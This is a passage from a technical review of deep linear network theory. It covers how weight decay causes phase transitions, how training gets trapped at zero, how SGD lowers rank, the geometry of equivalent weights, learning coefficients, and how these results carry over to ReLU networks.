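With three layers, the strength at the tie is half the target, so b = (s/2)^(1/3) and γ = b × s/2 = (s/2)^(4/3). A direction therefore survives only if s exceeds 2γ^(3/4), which is about 1.19 for γ = 0.5. For any number of layers from two up, the largest penalty that a direction of strength s can withstand is

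s^(2 − 2/L) × (L − 2)^(1 − 2/L) / (L − 1)^(2 − 2/L),

counting 0⁰ as 1. This agrees with the formula that Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derive by the same comparison.

| Layers | Target strength needed to survive | Learned strength just above that threshold | Target 3 ends at | Target 1 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | near 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | near 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
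| 3 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 2.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.70 | 0 |
| 16 | 3.02 | 2.82 | 0 | 0 |

Depth raises the threshold for survival, but the surviving directions lose less because the amount lost, s − a, is γ/b^(L−2). In very deep networks the threshold grows like √(Lγ), so a penalty that suits a shallow network can remove every direction in a deep one.

The formulas extend to inputs with unequal variances if the task's input directions are uncorrelated. With two layers, whether a direction survives depends only on its strength in the input-output covariance. If x_1 has variance 0.1 and the target coefficient is still 3, its covariance strength is 0.3, below the penalty of 0.5. The network drops x_1 and keeps x_2, even though x_2 has the smaller coefficient.

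### Fading and jumping

The difference between the loss at strength b and the loss at zero explains why the third column of the table starts near 0 and then moves away from it. The difference is

(γL/2) b² − s b^L + ½ b^(2L).

With two layers, the first two terms combine to (γ − s) b². The minimum is at zero while γ exceeds s, and it moves away gradually, to b² = s − γ, once γ drops below s. With three or more layers, the data term s b^L is much smaller than the penalty when b is small, however large s is. The loss therefore always rises as b leaves zero and can fall below its starting value only at larger b, so the minimum has to jump away from zero.

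Ladewig and colleagues match these two curves to the standard descriptions of phase transitions in physics. The two-layer network has a second-order transition, like a magnet that gradually loses its magnetisation as it warms, while deeper networks have first-order transitions, like water boiling. The penalty corresponds to an external field, and the strengths are the order parameters, the quantities that distinguish one phase from another.

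In the running task with two layers, as γ rises from zero, the strength of the weaker direction falls smoothly to zero at γ = 1, and that of the stronger one at γ = 3. With three layers, the best solution loses each direction abruptly. The weaker one's strength drops from 0.5 to 0 at γ ≈ 0.40, and the stronger one's drops from 1.5 to 0 at γ ≈ 1.72.

A network in training need not switch at those points. As the penalty slowly rises on a trained three-layer network, the weaker direction persists until γ ≈ 0.47, where its nonzero minimum vanishes and its strength drops from 0.25 to zero. Lowering the penalty again does not bring the direction back, because zero is still a local minimum. In simulations with task strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, Ladewig and colleagues found transitions where their formulas predicted.

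Two-layer networks instead slow down near their transition. When γ equals s, the strength decays like 1/(2t), whereas on either side of the transition it settles exponentially.

These results are exact when the input and input-output covariances share singular directions. Otherwise the directions of W rotate as the penalty changes, and Ladewig and colleagues prove only that, for two layers, learning still begins when γ falls below the largest strength of Σ_yx. They expect the rest of the cascade to occur too, and their simulations support this. With a limited number of examples, the transition points vary between samples, so averaging over samples blurs the transition.

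### When zero weights become a trap

Kawaguchi's theorem that every local minimum is global does not hold for deep networks with weight decay. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* that with three or more weight matrices, setting all weights to zero gives a local minimum for any data and any positive penalty. At zero, the loss curves upwards in every direction, and the curvature depends only on the penalty. With two matrices, zero is either a saddle or the global minimum.

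The slope above shows that, for small b, a direction grows only if b^(L−2) s exceeds γ. To avoid the trap, each layer must therefore start with a strength of at least about (γ/s)^(1/(L−2)). In the running task with three layers and γ = 0.5, this is 0.17 for the stronger direction. A network that starts with an end-to-end strength of 0.001 has a strength of only 0.1 in each layer. It learns both directions without weight decay, but with this penalty both shrink to zero, even though the best solution has an end-to-end strength of 2.64 in the stronger direction.

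The strength per layer that a direction needs to survive weight decay increases with depth. With s = 3 and a much smaller penalty of 0.01, it is 0.003 with three layers, 0.06 with four and 0.49 with ten.

Training can also get stuck after learning only some of the directions. Suppose γ is 0.1 and each of three layers starts at 0.05 in both task directions. The stronger direction grows because it starts above its threshold of about 0.03, but the weaker one decays because its threshold is about 0.1. Training ends near diag(2.93, 0, 0), even though a lower minimum with both directions exists. Ladewig and colleagues find that the local minima of networks with three or more layers are exactly the points where the r strongest directions, for some r, are at their nonzero minima and the rest are zero. As the penalty tends to zero, the minima that lack some directions become the saddles that unregularised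 training passes on its way to the solution.

Ziyin and colleagues analyze only networks with one output, but they allow any input covariance and include noise on the hidden units, such as dropout, which switches off random units at each step. For two layers, they prove that zero is the global minimum exactly when the length of the average of xy is at most √(γ_1 γ_2), where γ_1 and γ_2 are the penalties on the two layers. This condition doesn't depend on the width or the noise, and with equal penalties it is the two-layer threshold above.

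For deeper networks, every global minimum can be written in closed form, up to a single number that solves a polynomial equation. If the weights at the minimum are not all zero, each matrix between two hidden layers has rank one, and its entries differ only in sign. The entries have equal size because of the noise, since the error of a network that relies on a few units grows more when one of them drops out.

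This noise also makes deep networks harder to train. Suppose it multiplies each unit by a random factor with mean 1 and variance ν. The squared signal that a very deep network needs for any nonzero solution then grows by a factor of about 1 + ν/d per hidden layer of width d. Dropping half the units gives ν = 1, so with 50 hidden layers of ten units, the squared signal must be over a hundred times larger.

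Ziyin and colleagues warn that standard random initialisation, which starts weights at a size of roughly 1/√d, can put the network inside the trap when the signal is weak. For three weight matrices, they say the risk arises when the signal is well below γ/√d. The same calculation implies that the network can avoid the trap if the weights start larger, or if the penalty is switched on only after the network has fitted the data.

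### What happens inside each layer

Repeating the derivation of the conservation law with the weight-decay term −γW_l gives

dC_l/dt = −2γ C_l,

so the imbalance between adjacent layers is no longer constant but shrinks like e^(−2γt). With γ = 0.5 it falls by a factor of a thousand in about seven units of time.

In the two-layer network with λ = 10, the output layer revealed little about the running task. After further training with weight decay of 0.5, both layers have strengths of 1.58, 0.71 and 0. The surviving hidden directions also line up, so either layer now shows the structure of the task.

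Under a weaker penalty, the weights still become balanced, but much later. With γ = 0.001, the imbalance halves every 350 units of time, and a two-layer network fits the task long before the first halving. Lindsey and Menon distinguish a learning flow, which changes the end-to-end map while the weights stay balanced, from a regularising flow, which moves the weights towards balance while the map stays fixed. Ordinary training with weight decay mixes the two, so their convergence proof for the regularising flow does not directly apply to it.

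Unneeded directions disappear much faster than before. For aligned, balanced layers, the scalar equation becomes

da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − a) − Lγa.

With weight decay γ = 0.5, the third direction of the running task, which starts at 0.001, halves in 0.7 units of time in a two-layer network and in less than 0.5 units in a three-layer network. Without weight decay, halving takes 500 units with two layers and 3,800 with three.

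At the end of training, the layers are balanced, so each layer's row and column spaces have one dimension for each surviving task direction. The cutoff for the singular values is easier to choose because the remnants of the random initialization are gone.

Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Revealing the Structure of Deep Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, derive the same alignment without tracking the weights during training. They replace the regularised problem with its convex dual, whose solution determines the optimal weights. For two-layer networks with several outputs, they find that a hidden unit can be useful only if the input-output covariance along its input direction is at least as large as the penalty, so the penalty determines the rank. For deeper networks with one output, built as sums of parallel chains, they construct optimal weights in which each hidden matrix has rank one and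 aligns with the matrix before it. Their argument works for any convex loss and does not require white inputs or separable classes.

### Noise that can only lower the rank

In matrix completion, Wang and Jacot distinguish local minima whose rank is too low to fit the data from those whose rank is too high, which fit every known entry but fill in the missing ones badly. A small penalty avoids the minima whose rank is too low, because training first fits the known entries and only then reduces the weights. No such remedy exists for those whose rank is too high. For a small enough penalty there is always a local minimum with the lowest rank that fits the data, but finding that rank is NP-hard in general, so gradient descent cannot be expected to reach it every time.

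Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can get out. Wang and Jacot study networks with at least three layers, trained on one known entry at a time, which the algorithm draws at random with replacement. For each rank r they define a region of nearly balanced, bounded weights that have approximately rank r or less. If the penalty is small enough, and the step size is small enough for that penalty, they prove two things:

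- Once the weights enter the region, no later step can take them out, whichever entries the algorithm draws.
- For r of at least 1, training enters the region at some time with probability one, from any starting point.

The first result has the same cause as the trap at zero. When a direction's strength a is small, fitting the data increases it at a rate proportional to a^(2 − 2/L), while the penalty shrinks it at a rate proportional to a. With more than two layers, the penalty's effect is larger once a is small enough, so a direction that has nearly vanished cannot return.

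The second result depends on the algorithm happening to draw entries from the same r columns for a long time. Weight decay then shrinks the other columns almost to zero because nothing counteracts it there. The proof shows that the probability of this is at least (r/m)^T, where m is the smaller dimension of the matrix and T is the number of steps needed. T is at least of order 1/(penalty × step size).

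Wang and Jacot admit that the waiting time can be "absurdly large". SGD also cannot leave the region for r = 1 once it enters, so it eventually reaches rank one or zero even if fitting the data requires a higher rank. The useful solutions occur only at intermediate times. The common approximation of SGD as gradient descent with Gaussian noise does not reproduce this behaviour because it allows jumps to higher ranks as well as lower ones.

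Wang and Jacot's experiments use a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (1, ?) and (0.25, 1). Filling the gap with 4 gives rank one, but gradient descent almost always settles on a smaller number and rank two when the known off-diagonal entry is small. With three layers, a penalty of 0.1 and a step size of 0.2, SGD jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. They copied the network at various times and continued training the copies with a much smaller penalty and step size. Only the copies made after the jump recovered the missing entry. By the formula above, the guaranteed probability at these settings is around 10^(−15) or less, so the proof predicts actual waiting times poorly.

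When Wang and Jacot replaced 0.25 with 0.1, none of the five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did. They found it hard to construct a problem on which SGD succeeds and gradient descent fails, so the benefit of SGD may be limited to a narrow range of tasks.

The proof relies on long runs of similar draws, which most training programs rule out by shuffling the data and using every example once per pass. The theorem also covers only matrix completion. Wang and Jacot expect similar behaviour with the ordinary squared loss and in classification, but have not proved it.

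### Noise that favours large volumes

A different kind of noise acts only on the choice among equivalent weights. Its effect depends on the entropy of Menon and Yu, the logarithm of the volume of balanced weights that compute a given map. For square layers and a full-rank map with distinct strengths, they prove that, apart from a constant, the entropy is

½ × the sum over pairs i < j of log [(σ_i² − σ_j²) / (σ_i^(2/L) − σ_j^(2/L))].

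If two strengths coincide, the fraction becomes 0/0. Contreras, Nahas and Kotwal (2026), in *On the Entropy Formula for Real, Complex, and Quaternionic Deep Linear Networks*, resolve this by writing p = σ_i^(2/L) and q = σ_j^(2/L), which turns the fraction into

p^(L−1) + p^(L−2) q + ... + q^(L−1).

This is finite and positive when p = q, so the entropy of a deep linear network does not produce the repulsion seen in many random matrices, where the probability of finding two neighbouring eigenvalues close together tends to zero. Contreras and colleagues also extend the formula to complex and quaternion weights.

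For two 2-by-2 layers, the formula depends only on the sum of the strengths. For three, strengths of 2 and 2 have about 9% more volume than strengths close to 4 and 0. Volume therefore favours equal strengths, whereas weight decay favours unequal ones.

To describe the effect of noise, Menon and Yu subtract the entropy from the loss:

free energy = loss − τ × entropy,

where τ is the amount of noise. According to them, if random noise keeps rotating the hidden layers, the end-to-end map follows the gradient flow of this free energy. They leave the detailed theory to a companion paper.

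Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025), in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, work out where this flow ends for losses that treat all strengths alike and ignore the singular directions. They prove that the free energy has a single equilibrium, at which all strengths are equal and nonzero. For example, a loss of half the sum of squared strengths would on its own shrink the map to zero, but with two 3-by-3 layers and τ = 0.01, every strength settles at about 0.07. Noise therefore preserves the rank in this setting, the opposite of what Wang and Jacot prove for SGD. The two results are compatible because randomly rotating the hidden layers is a different kind of noise from randomly drawing training examples. Menon and Yu state that their theory does not yet include SGD.

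The theorem of Chen and colleagues doesn't cover matrix completion, because the loss there depends on the singular directions. For that case there is only Menon and Yu's conjecture that when many maps fit the data equally well, gradient descent finds those that minimise the free energy as τ tends to zero. Chen and colleagues point out that even for 2-by-2 matrices, the flow without noise is known to converge, but its limit is not yet known in general.

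The conjecture also seems to need a condition that keeps the strengths bounded. For a 2-by-2 matrix with one missing entry and two layers, the entropy is half the logarithm of the nuclear norm, plus a constant. The entropy grows without limit as the missing entry grows, while the loss stays at zero, so the free energy has no minimum for any positive τ. A small amount of weight decay would restore a minimum, since its penalty grows faster than the logarithm.

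## Telling apart weights that compute the same map

Weight decay and noise select among weights that compute the same end-to-end map. The layer widths and the rank of the map determine the shape of the set of these equivalent weights. A network's position in the set determines what its hidden layers represent and how the loss responds to small changes in the weights.

### Changes of hidden coordinates and changes beyond them

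Suppose the running task has only two hidden units. The target map diag(3, 1, 0) has rank 2, which equals the width of the hidden layer. Trager and colleagues show that when the rank and width are equal, any two sets of weights that compute the same map are related by an invertible change of hidden coordinates C, which replaces W_1 and W_2 with C W_1 and W_2 C^(-1). The solutions therefore form a smooth surface with four dimensions, one for each entry of C.

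That surface has two separate parts. Relative to a fixed solution, C has a positive determinant in one part and a negative determinant in the other, and no continuous path of invertible matrices connects the two. Each additional hidden layer of width 2 doubles the number of parts.

A third hidden unit joins the parts together and allows changes that no invertible matrix C can produce. Let W_1 and W_2 both be diag(√3, 1, 0). Raising the third diagonal entry of W_1 from 0 to 5 sends x_3 to the third hidden unit, but W_2 multiplies that unit by 0, so the output stays the same. This change raises the rank of W_1 from 2 to 3, and multiplying by an invertible matrix can't do that because it preserves rank. Raising only the third diagonal entry of W_2 also leaves the output unchanged, because W_1 sends nothing to the third hidden unit. Raising both entries connects x_3 to the third output and changes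 the map.

### A set made of smooth pieces

The set of weights that compute the same map can have corners and crossings. For example, a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output computes the zero map whenever W_1 or W_2 is zero. If W_2 is zero, the two weights in W_1 are free and form a plane. If W_1 is zero, the single weight in W_2 is free and forms a line. The line crosses the plane at the origin, where the set is not a smooth surface of any dimension.

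Shewchuk and Bhattacharya divide every such set into smooth pieces, called strata, by grouping weights with the same rank list. In this example, the pieces are the origin, the line without the origin, and the plane without the origin. All points of a piece are alike, in the sense that for any two of them, some invertible linear transformation of weight space maps the piece to itself and one point to the other.

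The ranks also determine the dimension of each piece. For two weight matrices, let r_1, r_2 and r be the ranks of W_1, W_2 and W. The dimension is the number of weights minus

r(d_0 + d_2 − r) + (d_1 − r_1)(d_0 − r_1) + (d_2 − r_2)(d_1 − r_2) + (r_1 − r)(r_2 − r).

Each term counts conditions on the weights. The two terms that contain d_1 count the conditions that fix the ranks of W_1 and W_2, and (r_1 − r)(r_2 − r) counts those that fix the rank of the product at r. The remaining r(d_0 + d_2 − r) conditions pick out the map W from all maps of that rank. In the running task with three hidden units, the solutions in which both matrices have rank 2 form a piece of dimension 8. If one of the matrices has rank 3, the dimension is 9.

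The rank lists also determine which pieces touch. One piece lies in the border of another exactly when none of its ranks is higher and at least one is lower. Otherwise the second piece never comes arbitrarily close to any point of the first. The rank condition is necessary because tiny changes to the weights never lower a rank. To prove it sufficient, Shewchuk and Bhattacharya had to solve a combinatorial puzzle, which took them three months. In the running task, the 8-dimensional piece lies in the border of both 9-dimensional pieces, neither of which lies in the border of the other.

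The largest example is a network with four inputs, six hidden units and five outputs, which has 54 weights and computes a map of rank 1. The weight settings that compute this same map form 17 pieces. The table gives their dimensions.

| | W_1 has rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_2 has rank 5 | 31 | 34 | | |
| Rank 4 | 29 | 33 | 35 | |
| Rank 3 | 25 | 30 | 33 | 34 |
| Rank 2 | 19 | 25 | 29 | 31 |
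| Rank 1 | 11 | 18 | 23 | 26 |

The empty cells are rank pairs that cannot occur, because Sylvester's inequality limits the sum of the two ranks to 7. Each piece borders all the pieces that are higher in the table, further to the right, or both. Three pieces, of dimensions 34, 35 and 34, border nothing larger, so no single piece comes arbitrarily close to every point of the set. The smallest piece, of dimension 11, borders all the others. Balanced weights always lie in it because their layers have the same rank as the map. The weights that remain after weight decay also lie there.

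### Connecting and swapping moves

Shewchuk and Bhattacharya move from one piece to a bordering piece through small changes to a single weight matrix. They call these changes barcode moves because each one rearranges the ends of a few bars in the barcode.

A connecting move joins a bar that ends at one layer to a bar that starts at the next. When both matrices of the running task are diag(√3, 1, 0), the bar for the third input covers only layer 0, and the bar for the idle third hidden direction covers only layer 1. Changing the third diagonal entry of W_1 from 0 to 0.1 joins them into one bar that covers both layers. The map stays the same because the new bar stops before the output. The small change to W_2 that let training leave the saddle at diag(3, 0, 0) was also a connecting move.

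A swapping move exchanges the ends of two overlapping bars, and doing this without changing the map requires at least three weight matrices. For example, suppose a network has one input, hidden layers of two units and one unit, and one output. W_1 sends x to (x, 0), W_2 sends (h_1, h_2) to h_2, and W_3 is zero. One bar runs from the input to layer 1 and ends there because W_2 discards h_1. Another runs from layer 1 to layer 2 and ends there because W_3 is zero. If W_2 instead sends (h_1, h_2) to h_2 + 0.1 h_1, the input reaches layer 2, so its bar covers layers 0 to 2 and the other bar shrinks to layer 1 alone. W_1 and W_2 both still have rank 1, but the rank of their product rises from 0 to 1. The output remains zero because W_3 is zero.

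A sequence of these two moves can cross any border between pieces. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya suggest that larger versions of the moves could replace a network that trains slowly with an equivalent one that trains faster, but they have not tested this.

### Four classes of solutions

Ranks give the number of directions that pass through a layer but don't identify which input directions they are. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) sorts the solutions of two-layer networks by how they treat three kinds of input direction. Relevant directions affect the least-squares prediction, irrelevant ones vary in the data without affecting the prediction, and unobserved ones never occur in the data. In the running task, x_1 and x_2 are relevant and x_3 is irrelevant. Adding a fourth input, x_4, that is zero in every training example gives the task an unobserved direction.

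The four classes differ in what they minimise:

- Any exact fit reaches the lowest possible training loss, with no further requirement.
- A least-squares map is an exact fit whose end-to-end map is the minimum-norm solution, which ignores unobserved inputs.
- A solution of smallest representation norm is an exact fit that minimises the squared length of the hidden vectors plus the sum of squared weights in W_2.
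- A solution of smallest weight norm is an exact fit that minimises the sum of all squared weights.

Braun and colleagues sum the squared lengths of the hidden vectors over the data. The examples below use the average instead, which only changes how the strengths are divided between the two layers.

| Class | Third input (irrelevant) | Fourth input (unobserved) | Row space of W_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
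| Any exact fit | W_1 may respond if W_2 cancels the result | W_1 and the output may respond | may include hidden directions that no training input reaches |
| Least-squares map | W_1 may respond if W_2 cancels the result | W_1 may respond if W_2 cancels the result | may include hidden directions outside the column space of W_1 |
| Smallest representation norm | in the null space of W_1 | W_1 and the output may respond | only the hidden directions of x_1 and x_2 |
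| Smallest weight norm | in the null space of W_1 | in the null space of W_1 | equal to the column space of W_1 |

Among exact fits, the column space of W_1 can be almost anything, as long as W_2 can still separate the relevant inputs from the irrelevant one. For example, let the three hidden units be x_1 + x_3, x_2 and x_3. The first unit mixes a relevant input with an irrelevant one, but W_2 can subtract the third unit from the first and multiply by 3 to recover 3x_1. The hidden vector that x_3 produces, (1, 0, 1), then lies in the null space of W_2. With only two hidden units, both would be needed to carry x_1 and x_2, leaving none for subtracting x_3, so W_1 would have to give x_3 zero weight.

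In every class, the column space of W_2 must contain the first two output directions. In an exact fit or a least-squares map, it may also contain the third, if W_2 maps to it from hidden directions that receive no input from W_1. This cannot happen in the two smallest-norm classes, because the extra weights would add to the norm without improving the fit.

For smallest weight norm, the solutions have the form

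W_1 = R √S V^T and W_2 = U √S R^T,

where U, S and V come from the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map, keeping only the nonzero strengths, and the columns of R are perpendicular hidden directions of length 1. These are balanced weights, and R is the only freedom left. With three hidden units and the original three inputs, R has three degrees of freedom, compared with up to nine for the exact fits.

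Some of the classes coincide for simpler data. If every input direction occurs in the data, any exact fit is the least-squares map. If the inputs are also white, minimizing the representation norm gives the same solutions as minimizing the weight norm. The running task without x_4 therefore has only two distinct classes.

### What the hidden layer represents

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often compare two networks through a similarity table, which holds the dot product of the hidden vectors for each pair of inputs. In the two smallest-norm classes, the data determine this table completely. The hidden vectors are fixed up to a rotation or reflection, which does not affect dot products. In the running task, the similarity of inputs x and x' is

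3 x_1 x_1' + x_2 x_2'.

Weights that fit the data exactly or compute the least-squares map can produce almost any table of hidden-layer similarities. For example, W_1 = diag(√3, 1, 10) and W_2 = diag(√3, 1, 0) still compute the target, but they add the term 100 x_3 x_3' to the similarity. The inputs (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) require opposite outputs. Their similarity is −4 under the weights with the smallest norm but 96 under these weights, which give their hidden vectors a cosine of about 0.92. Someone who looked only at this hidden layer would conclude that the task depends mainly on x_3.

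Braun and colleagues made the same point with a task whose items belong to a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task exactly while the items' hidden vectors, plotted as points, form an elephant. They also moved networks' weights at random through the set of solutions. The outputs did not change, but a linear decoder trained on the initial hidden vectors quickly stopped working.

These results affect a common test of whether two networks work alike, which uses linear regression to predict one network's hidden vectors from the other's. In the simulations, how good the prediction was depended mainly on the class of solution and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Hidden layers that carried irrelevant inputs as well as relevant ones were good predictors of other layers, because they contained more directions, but were hard to predict from layers that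 carried only relevant inputs.

Good performance on new data does not determine the hidden representation either. Networks that fit the training data exactly can differ in their predictions only along input directions absent from that data, so even those with the lowest error on a second data set can have almost arbitrary hidden vectors for the training inputs.

### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

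Noise of variance σ² on each input raises the expected loss by σ²/2 times the sum of squared entries of the end-to-end map. This favours least-squares maps but does not distinguish between weights that compute the same map. With σ² = 0.01, the balanced solution diag(√3, 1, 0) and the network with the entry of 10 both have an expected loss of 0.05. A network that also responded to the unobserved x_4 with strength 2 would have an expected loss of 0.07.

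Noise in the weights has a different effect, because noise in W_2 multiplies the hidden vectors and noise in W_1 passes through W_2. In the running task, independent noise of variance σ² on every weight raises the expected loss by

1.5 σ² × (sum of all squared weights) + 13.5 σ⁴.

With σ² = 0.01, the loss is about 0.12 for the balanced solution and about 1.62 for the network with the entry of 10, although both compute the same map. More generally, Braun and colleagues prove that if the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, only the solutions with the smallest representation norm minimise this loss. They suggest that robustness to such noise could help explain why different networks, including brains, arrive at similar representations. Their analysis does not cover which solutions training reaches.

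### Zero curvature is not always flatness

Moving along the set of equivalent weights leaves the loss unchanged, so the dimension of each piece of the set is the number of flat directions along it. People often estimate this number by counting the directions in which the loss has zero curvature, but that count is too high where pieces meet.

At the balanced solution of the running task, the curvature is zero in ten of the 18 directions in weight space. Eight of them run along the piece of the solution set that contains this solution. Of the other two, one raises the third diagonal entry of W_1 and the other that of W_2, and each leads onto a different 9-dimensional piece. Raising both entries to a leaves the solution set, because the third output then responds to x_3 with strength a². The loss rises by ½a⁴, which has no curvature at a = 0. For a = 0.1 the rise is 0.00005, whereas adding 0.1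 to the first diagonal entry of W_1 raises the loss by 0.015.

In the 4-6-5 network, at an exact fit on the smallest piece, the loss has zero curvature in 46 of the 54 directions, although no piece has more than 35 dimensions. On the 35-dimensional piece, the loss has zero curvature in exactly 35 directions.

### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures flatness by volume instead of curvature. Within a bounded region of weight space, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum falls roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. A lower coefficient means that a larger volume of weights fits the data almost as well as the best weights do.

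If a model with p weights has a single best setting, around which the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is p/2. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that this is why classical statistics measures complexity by counting parameters, and why the count is misleading for neural networks.

The running task with three hidden units has 18 weights, so parameter counting would give 9. The correct value follows from the shape of the loss near the balanced solution. In suitable coordinates, the loss there behaves like a sum of nine squares. Eight are squares of separate coordinates, and the ninth is (ab)², where a and b are the third diagonal entries of W_1 and W_2. Keeping u² below ε confines u to an interval of length proportional to √ε, so each of the eight contributes ½ to the exponent. The region where (ab)² is below ε has an area proportional to √ε times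 a logarithm, so this term also contributes ½. The total is

λ = 8 × ½ + ½ = 4.5.

In Bayesian statistics, the learning coefficient λ determines how heavily a model is penalized for complexity. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the average probability that a model gives to n observations, where the average is over its possible weights. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives it as n times the average loss at the true weights plus λ log n, with smaller corrections. For 1,000 observations, the complexity term is about 31 for the running task, half of the 62 expected from counting its 18 weights. The theory averages over all weights, so it does not by itself predict where gradient descent will end up.

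Exact coefficients are hard to calculate for most networks, but Aoyagi found a formula for deep linear ones. The same problem is the subject of *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), which also treats small ReLU networks. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, showed that Aoyagi's complicated formula has a simple meaning:

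λ = ½ × (number of weights − largest dimension of the set of equivalent weights).

For the running task this is again (18 − 9)/2 = 4.5, and for the 4-6-5 network it is (54 − 35)/2 = 9.5. In other models, the right-hand side is only an upper limit. For example, a loss of w⁴ in a single weight has a coefficient of ¼ instead of ½. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because their crossings add at most a logarithmic factor to the volume.

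The coefficient can still be far below half the number of weights. A network with 20 square layers of width 10 has 2,000 weights, but its coefficient is 27.5 when the target map is zero. Adding more layers of the same width would not change the coefficient. For a zero target, reordering the widths does not change it either, which surprised Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi. Widths 2, 2 and 3 give ten weights and widths 2, 3 and 2 give twelve, but the coefficient is 2 in both cases.

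One can also define a local coefficient from the volume near a single solution. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), the coefficient of the whole network is the lowest local value among its best solutions. The paper suggests that the local values of deep linear networks probably differ little, but it leaves the question open. They do differ in the 4-6-5 network, where the local coefficient is 19/2 = 9.5 on the 35-dimensional piece and 20/2 = 10 on the two 34-dimensional pieces that don't border a larger piece.

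### The largest flat subspaces

Most of the set of equivalent weights is curved, like the hyperbola for two scalar weights, which contains no straight line. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) look for subspaces of weight changes that preserve the outputs on a data set however large the changes are. In a layerwise invariant subspace, one can also choose each layer's change independently.

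We can count the independent directions in which a single layer of a linear network can change without changing the network's map. If the data span the input space, this count is the number of weights in the layer minus the rank of the upstream product times the rank of the downstream product. On the smallest piece of the 4-6-5 network, this gives 24 − 4 = 20 for W_1 and 30 − 5 = 25 for W_2.

The two sets of changes do not all combine, because a change to W_1 can fill a hidden direction that a change to W_2 connects to the output. Lanzillotta and Hofmann show that the largest possible dimension has a closed form for two-layer linear networks without constant terms. For data that span the input space, a short calculation gives it in terms of the interval counts:

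d_0 n(0, 1) + d_2 n(1, 2) + max(d_0, d_2) n(1, 1).

A hidden direction that W_2 discards can receive any combination of the d_0 inputs without changing the map. One that W_1 leaves unfilled can feed any combination of the d_2 outputs. An idle direction can do either, but not both, so the invariant subspace is largest when idle directions connect to whichever of the input and output layers has more units. The smallest piece of the 4-6-5 network has five idle directions, and the network has five outputs, so the largest layerwise invariant subspace has dimension 5 × 5 = 25. On the 35-dimensional piece the formula gives 8 + 15 = 23, so at least part of the remaining freedom is curved or requires coordinated changes to both layers.

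Some coordinated changes to the layers also follow straight lines in weight space, and the layerwise count omits them. For example, subtracting t times the second row of W_1 from its first row, while adding t times the first column of W_2 to its second column, preserves the product W_2 W_1 for every t.

For deeper linear networks, Lanzillotta and Hofmann derive a layer-by-layer recursion. It must track the exact orientation of the hidden subspace that earlier changes can reach, which makes it a continuous optimisation problem with no known efficient solution. A simpler method takes the largest compatible set of changes at each layer in turn, but its result can depend on the order of the layers. On the smallest piece of the 4-6-5 network, starting at the input uses up all five idle directions and gives a subspace of dimension 20, while starting at the output gives 25.

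## Testing the predictions on nonlinear networks

For any single input, a ReLU network without constant terms acts as a linear network. Each hidden unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, and a diagonal matrix D_l(x) can record this with a 1 for each active unit in layer l and a 0 for each inactive one. The output is then

W_L D_(L−1)(x) W_(L−1) ... D_1(x) W_1 x.

All inputs that activate the same units share one linear map, which has its own null spaces and barcode. The difficulty is in training, because the same weights must work for many patterns of active units at once.

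### What a ReLU does to the linear results

A ReLU network can compute the running task with four hidden units. Let W_1 map the input to (√3 x_1, −√3 x_1, x_2, −x_2). The first output is √3 times the difference between the first two units, and the second output is the difference between the last two. The input (1, 1, 1) activates the first and third units, while (−1, −1, 1) activates the second and fourth. The two inputs therefore pass through perpendicular planes in the hidden space, and for each input the network discards the directions it uses for the other.

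The weight matrices alone do not show this switching. Their product is diag(6, 2, 0), twice the map that the network computes. The same factor of two appears whenever a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases computes a linear map, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. For other functions the product can be useless: if W_1 sends x to (x, −x) and W_2 adds the two hidden units, the product is zero, but the network computes |x|.

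Training no longer has a single error matrix either. With one hidden layer, the update for W_1 is proportional to the average over the examples of

D_1(x) W_2^T e(x) x^T,

where e(x) is the error on that example. Every row is still a combination of training inputs, so input directions that the data lack stay frozen. But the mask D_1(x) can move the columns out of the row space of W_2, which releases most frozen hidden directions. For example, let W_1 have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let W_2 be (1, 1, 2). Neither matrix uses the hidden direction (1, 1, −1), so it would stay frozen in a linear network. The input (2, −1) activates only the first and third units, so the columns of its update are multiples of (1, 0, 2). The dot product with (1, 1, −1) is −1, and the direction starts to move.

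ReLU networks also lose much of the conservation law. Let w be a hidden unit's incoming weights, v its outgoing weights and h its output. Under gradient flow, w · dw/dt and v · dv/dt both equal the average of (v · e) h, because h is w · x when the unit is active and zero otherwise. The difference ‖v‖² − ‖w‖² therefore stays constant for each unit. Summing over the units gives the law for whole layers that Ji and Telgarsky credit to Du and colleagues. A hidden layer of 1,024 units has 1,024 of these constants, compared with 524,800 in a linear network. The bound on the angle between adjacent layers needs all 524,800, so small starting weights no longer guarantee alignment, only that each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have nearly the same length. With smooth activation functions such as GELU, a rounded version of the ReLU, even the law for single units generally fails.

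A ReLU network also allows fewer changes of hidden coordinates than a linear network. Without changing the function, one can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. For three hidden units, this leaves three continuous degrees of freedom instead of nine. Rotating the hidden layer usually changes the function, so individual units matter in a way they do not in a linear network.

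### Networks with gates

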